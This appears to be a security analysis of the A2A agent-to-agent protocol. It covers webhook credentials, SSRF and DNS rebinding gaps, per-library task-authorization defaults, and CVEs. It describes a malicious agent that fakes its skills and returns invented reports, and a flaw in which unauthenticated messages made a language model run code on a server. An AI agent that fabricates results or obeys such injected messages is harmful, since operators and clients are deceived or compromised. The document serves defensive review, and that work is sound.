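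Under version 1.0, a fixed secret combined with fetching is the best choice for a client that can reach the server. It needs no extension, and an attacker who steals the secret can trigger unnecessary calls but cannot insert a false report. Signed tokens with a body hash are more useful when a client has to act on the notification itself, for example because the program that receives notifications has no credentials for the vetting server.

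GetTask can't reveal that the vetting agent's report is false. Lotfi and colleagues describe a malicious agent that advertises skills it doesn't have, accepts a task and returns invented artifacts. The agent follows the protocol, so no error occurs. If the vetting agent never searched the sanctions lists, GetTask will still return its false report over an authenticated connection, and a signature will prove only who issued it. Neither check can detect that an intruder has steered an honest agent towards the wrong company.

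As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose that third parties attest to an agent's skills and that clients verify the attestation before delegating sensitive tasks. This would make it harder for an unqualified agent to win the work, but the researchers acknowledge that it wouldn't show that the agent did a particular job properly. The manufacturer can check some facts itself, such as Halden's registration number in the public register, and for a large contract it can order a second report from an unrelated firm.

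## What A2A libraries enforce by default

Most developers build an A2A server by installing a library and adapting its example code, so the checks that protect a task are usually the ones the library runs by default. A2A has six official libraries, for Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C# and Rust, and Ghumare warns that they don't reach new versions at the same time. The JavaScript library reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification did.

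A library that leaves a check to the application can still be useful for building a conforming server, but the developer has to know that the check is missing.

### The official Python library

The library's issues and pull requests, which share one numbering sequence, show how its protections developed.

**Caller identity (443).** Around August or September 2025, pstephengoogle proposed passing the caller's context to the task store, the code that saves and loads tasks. Without it, the store receives only a task ID, which doesn't identify the caller. Ecosyste.ms' *a2aproject/a2a-python issues and pull requests*, an index from early 2026, lists the proposal as open, but that entry is probably out of date. According to A2A Project's *Releases* (2026), version 1.0.0-alpha.1 (10 April) made the caller's context mandatory in the code that supports older clients, and version 1.0.2 (24 April) fixed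 the server to deliver notifications "across all owners" (1016). That fix was probably needed because the library already stored webhook configs by owner.

The 1.0.2 fix makes the owner check at registration more important, because the sender now uses every config on a task, whoever registered it.

Separating data by owner also depends on the application's login code. In version 1.0, developers add the A2A routes to their own web application, and a `build_user` function lets them customize how the library represents the caller. If that function returned the same user for everyone, the library would treat every caller as the owner of every task.

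Issue 786 is a request for SSRF protection and task authorization, opened between late January and late March 2026, judging by its number. The library's separation of owners covers at least part of the task authorization request. The SSRF request was still unresolved around the end of April, when ishymko opened issue 1023 to prepare for that protection.

**Context IDs (895).** amit-raut's March pull request combined an optional record of context owners with a check on Agent Card addresses. No release from 1.0.0-alpha.1 to 1.1.0 (29 May) lists it. The project moved the Agent Card check to a separate issue (975) and left context ownership to developers.

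**Shared URL validation (1023).** ishymko proposed a single validator for webhooks and Agent Cards. It would look up a hostname's IP addresses, check them against a list of rules and return the checked addresses, so the sender could connect without another lookup. One rule would block private networks, with exceptions for companies that use them legitimately. In the sketch, the list of rules is empty by default, so a developer who chose no rules would get no protection. The issue covers only the validator, and webhooks would need a further change under 786. In June the issue had no assignee and no linked pull request.

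**The Authorization header (pull requests 598 and 644).** The library ignored the `authentication` field in a webhook config and sent only the notification token. On 16 December 2025, Tareqox proposed sending the header for the Bearer scheme (*feat: add Bearer authentication support for push notifications*). On 25 January 2026, wondr-wclabs proposed a more general version (*feat: add auth header to push notifications*). In June, wondr-wclabs adapted it to the 1.0 config format and 1,736 tests passed, but both pull requests were still open.

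This omission breaks the specification's rule that the server MUST send the credentials in the config. The specification's example of attaching a webhook to a first message has an `authentication` field but no token. A Python server with this flaw would send that webhook's notifications without any secret, so the client would have to reject them all or accept them unverified.

It would be safer for the project to release the URL check before the other fix, or to release both together, because SSRF is more dangerous when the attacker controls the Authorization header.

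A2A Project's *A2A Python SDK* lists 1.1.2 as the current version in July 2026. It is unclear whether that version or a later one added URL validation or the Authorization header, so developers should check the release notes before relying on either.

### Java: authorization that developers must switch on

The Java library has offered per-user task authorization since version 1.1.0, but the developer has to supply a component, called a provider, that decides who may access what. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released*, from August 2026, describes how the library decides whether a caller may read a task:

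1. If there is no provider, it allows access.
2. If there is a provider but no information about the current call, it denies access.
3. Otherwise, it asks the provider.

Quarkus calls this logic "fail-closed", meaning it denies access when something is missing. That is true of the second case but not the first, which is where a new developer starts. The two built-in task stores follow this logic, but anyone who writes a different store has to call the same function.

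Version 1.2.0 also added a check that the caller is allowed to read the tasks a message cites in `referenceTaskIds`. Previously, the library could load those tasks without this check, which let unauthorized callers find out whether a task existed.

The same release, version 1.2.0, also changed a default for servers assembled with CDI, Java's standard way of connecting components. These servers previously ignored the list of cited tasks, but now load those tasks and pass them to the agent. If the vetting firm upgraded without adding a provider, the competitor could cite the Halden task in its own message and ask the agent to summarize it. The firm can prevent this by setting `a2a.request-context.populate-referred-tasks` to `false`, but the competitor could still read the task directly until the firm adds a provider.

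An application can now also count a task's subscribers and close all its streams on demand, which helps when a stream continues after a client loses access. This disconnects legitimate subscribers too, but they can reconnect, and the provider can refuse the client that lost access.

### Go and C#: opposite defaults for webhooks

NewReleases' *github a2aproject/a2a-go v2.4.0* (2026), a copy of the Go library's 28 July release notes, lists two relevant changes. The component that sends push notifications now enables SSRF protection by default (374), which suggests that developers previously had to enable it. The library also now enforces authorization between tenants when it retrieves a task or uses stored webhook configs (357). Anyone running an earlier version for several customers has good reason to upgrade.

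The C# library leaves nearly all security checks to the application. The A2A Project's *Security Guide* (June 2026) states that the library applies no authentication or authorization, doesn't tie tasks to a caller and doesn't validate webhook addresses. The library stores webhook configs but leaves delivery to the developer, so a server that uses only the library's code can't send a notification to an internal machine. The risk arises when the developer writes the delivery code, possibly without having read the guide.

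The guide gives that developer better advice than section 13.2 of the specification does. It recommends a firewall for outgoing requests and a challenge to prove who owns a webhook address, the two measures that version 1.0 dropped from the 2025 documentation.

It also warns that the library by default returns an error's text to the caller if an unexpected error occurs while the server handles a request. If the developer's webhook check failed with a message such as "connection to 10.0.0.8 refused", the competitor could learn about the internal network. Applications should replace these messages before the server sends them.

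### Independent servers

Several independent libraries do check webhook addresses, but their code or documentation shows gaps.

When a client registers a webhook, *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* rejects private IP addresses, `localhost` and names ending in `.local` or `.internal`. Before delivery, it looks up the name and checks every address it finds. The HTTP library looks up the name again when it connects, so DNS rebinding is still possible, despite a code comment to the contrary. The check runs only once, before up to three delivery attempts. If the first two time out, the third begins about a minute after the check, which gives an attacker time to change the DNS record.

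The same library's sender uses an HTTP connector that rejects HTTPS addresses by default. As written, the sender seems able to deliver only to unencrypted webhooks, so anyone who can observe the traffic can read the notification secret. A developer can avoid this by supplying a different sender.

ADK-Rust checks an address only if the client wrote it as an IP address. A host name that resolves to a private IP address passes because the check never looks it up. The list of blocked ranges also omits link-local addresses, including the cloud metadata address.

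A2AKit, a Python library, has safer defaults. According to its *push notifications* page, it accepts only HTTPS webhooks, blocks private and link-local IPv4 ranges and doesn't follow redirects. It also delivers to different webhooks in parallel, which makes it harder to map a network by timing deliveries.

protoLabs AI's *A2A protocol* documents a template for building agents. The template looks up a webhook's name once and rejects private addresses, which protoLabs AI admits is not a full defence against DNS rebinding. All callers share one authorization context, so a developer who serves several customers has to add separation between them.

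The table compares these defaults. A question mark means the default is unclear, and "app" means the application has to provide the function. The table omits the official JavaScript and Rust libraries because all six of their server defaults are unclear.

| Library | Task ID generator | Owner check | URL check at registration | Recheck at delivery | Redirects | Credentials sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
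| Python 1.1.0 (official) | UUID | Appears to separate data by owner | None | None | Not followed, unless the developer's HTTP client allows them | Token only |
| Java 1.2.0 (official) | ? | Only with a provider | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Go 2.4.0 (official) | ? | Between tenants | ? | On by default, method unclear | ? | ? |
| C# (official, June 2026) | ? | App | App | App | App | App |
| *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* | ? | ? | Written address only | DNS lookup without pinning | Not followed | Token; Bearer or Basic |
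| ADK-Rust 0.9.0 | ? | ? | ? | Written address only | Up to ten | Token; always Bearer |
| A2AKit | ? | ? | ? | Private ranges, pinning unclear | Not followed | Token; Authorization header |
| protoLabs AI template | ? | None | One DNS lookup, timing unclear | ? | ? | Secret from either field |

A weak entry doesn't make every server built on that library vulnerable, because the application or a firewall may supply the missing check.

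### One secret, two fields and two header names

A client can put its notification secret in the config's `token` field or in `authentication`. According to protoLabs AI, the official JavaScript library uses `token` by default, while other clients use `authentication`. A server that reads only one field sends some clients notifications without their secret. Those clients reject every notification with an authentication error (401) and silently go back to polling. protoLabs AI estimates that this would affect half of all clients but gives no data. Its template reads both fields and uses `token` if a config contains both.

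Suppose the purchasing agent uses only the `authentication` field, with the scheme `Bearer`, as in the specification's example. The result depends on the vetting firm's library:

- The official Python library, in the versions described above, sends no secret.
- *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* compares the scheme with `bearer` in lower case. Unless other code has already converted the capital letter, it sends no Authorization header and only logs a warning. HTTP treats the two spellings as the same.
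- ADK-Rust sends the correct header, but it would also label Basic credentials as Bearer, which a client expecting Basic would reject.

If the purchasing agent uses `token` instead, the header name depends on the library. The official Python library and A2AKit send `X-A2A-Notification-Token`, while the two Rust libraries send `a2a-notification-token`. HTTP ignores capitalization in header names, but the `X-` prefix makes these different headers. A2AKit's example webhook reads only `X-A2A-Notification-Token`, so it would reject every notification from either Rust library.

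These failures are safe as long as the client keeps rejecting the notifications. But a developer under pressure to make webhooks work may check the secret only when the header is present. An attacker can then omit the header, and the webhook will accept a forged notification.

A client that works with several libraries can put a long random secret in each field and accept either header name for the token. It should reject a notification if any secret is wrong, and must reject one that has no secret, whatever library the server uses. Fetching the task with GetTask still protects the client if this check goes wrong.

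### Version 0.3 compatibility modes

Version 1.0 changed the format of requests and notifications, so libraries need a compatibility mode to work with agents that still use version 0.3. The Python library supports both versions in all three bindings, as client and as server.

In the webhook config, `authentication` contains a list called `schemes` in version 0.3 but a single `scheme` in version 1.0. A server that receives the old form but reads only the new field finds no scheme. If it ignores unknown fields, it may store the webhook without usable credentials and report success.

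Even version 0.3 has more than one format in practice. An A2A library documented on HexDocs, the documentation site for Elixir packages, needs a special setting to handle the nonstandard HTTP format in the official JavaScript and Python libraries. Some field names differ in that format, including those in the webhook config. The official Go library added the version 0.3 HTTP format only in release 2.4.0.

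Clients can also miss valid notifications. A2AKit's example webhook reads the Task ID from a top-level field called `id`, but a version 1.0 status update puts it in `statusUpdate.taskId`. State names have changed too, from `completed` to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. A client that looks only for the old name may never detect that the Halden check has finished. If it also returns a success code for notifications it can't interpret, nothing prompts the server to send them again.

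A compatibility mode also gives attackers a second way to reach the same tasks. If the vetting firm protects only its version 1.0 routes with a login, the competitor can try the version 0.3 routes. The two interfaces may also support different operations. For example, version 1.1.0 of the Python library removed ListTasks from its version 0.3 HTTP adapter (1068). Operators should run the two-account test through both interfaces and switch off version 0.3 once no client needs it.

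### What the conformance tests cover

The A2A project has two automated test suites. The Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK) checks a server against the specification, and the Integration Testing Kit (ITK) checks whether the official libraries work together. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* reports testing the Java library with both, including TCK tests for versions 1.0 and 0.3. Ghumare recommends the A2A Inspector, a web tool that displays an agent's raw messages next to a validation report.

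The TCK does call the webhook config operations. In *[Bug]: TCK CI failure after a2a-tck PR #129* (issue 697 in the Java project), CokeLee777 reported that the Java library began to fail because of a missing "s" in a method name, after the TCK renamed the operation for listing configs on 27 February 2026.

It is unclear whether either kit uses a second account to request someone else's task, registers a webhook at a private address or checks which credentials reach a webhook. The Python library's history suggests that a credential test either doesn't exist or doesn't block releases. Tareqox proposed the Authorization header in December 2025, and the project then released five versions, from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, without listing a fix.

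As with MCP, access tests are hard to include in a general kit because each server has its own login system. A kit can't fail a server for accepting a private webhook address, because the specification only recommends the URL check, but it could report a warning. Webhook credentials are easier to test, since the kit can run its own webhook and record the headers that arrive.

Individual projects can go further, as WildFly did when it added authorization tests for every transport to A2A Jakarta, its software for running A2A agents on Java servers. An operator can test webhooks in a few minutes by registering one with a different secret in each field, then checking which secrets arrive and in which header.

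### Published advisories

The most severe advisory against A2A software, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47391* (2026), concerns an official example server in PraisonAI versions before 4.6.40. The server accepted A2A messages without a login and listened on all network interfaces, and its agent had a calculator that ran input as Python code. A stranger could therefore send a message that made the language model run code on the server. The finder confirmed this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which created a marker file on the test machine.

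*PYSEC-2026-478*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the same flaw 9.8 out of 10, a score that reflects the code execution. The entry also reports that PraisonAI's default A2A server let callers list, read and cancel tasks without logging in. Version 4.6.40 fixes the code execution flaw, but it is unclear whether it also closed access to the tasks, so operators should require a login in any version.

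PraisonAI is safer with webhooks. Its documentation shows that the default server rejects attempts to register them, returning an error that push notifications are unsupported. Like users of the C# library, developers who use PraisonAI take on the SSRF risk only when they write their own sender.

IBM published the other confirmed advisory on 4 September 2026, covering the DNS rebinding flaw in ContextForge MCP Gateway (CVE-2026-77822). Operators who can't upgrade can switch off A2A by setting `MCPGATEWAY_A2A_ENABLED` to `False`. The AgenticMail flaw (CVE-2026-57494) involved the same kind of missing task check, but it was not in A2A software.

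There appears to be no public CVE for a task-access or webhook flaw in an official A2A library. Snyk's *@a2a-js/sdk vulnerabilities* listed no direct vulnerabilities in the JavaScript library in June 2026, when the package had about 871,000 downloads a week. The C# project had published no advisories by June, and A2A-RS, AGNTCY's Rust library, had published none by April.

These empty lists are weak evidence, because projects sometimes fix security flaws without publishing an advisory. The Go release notes list the missing authorization between tenants as an ordinary bug, without a severity or CVE number. The Java announcement describes the unchecked access to cited tasks the same way, and includes thanks to people who had reported security issues. A company that relies on a vulnerability scanner could miss both fixes, so A2A server maintainers should also read their library's release notes.
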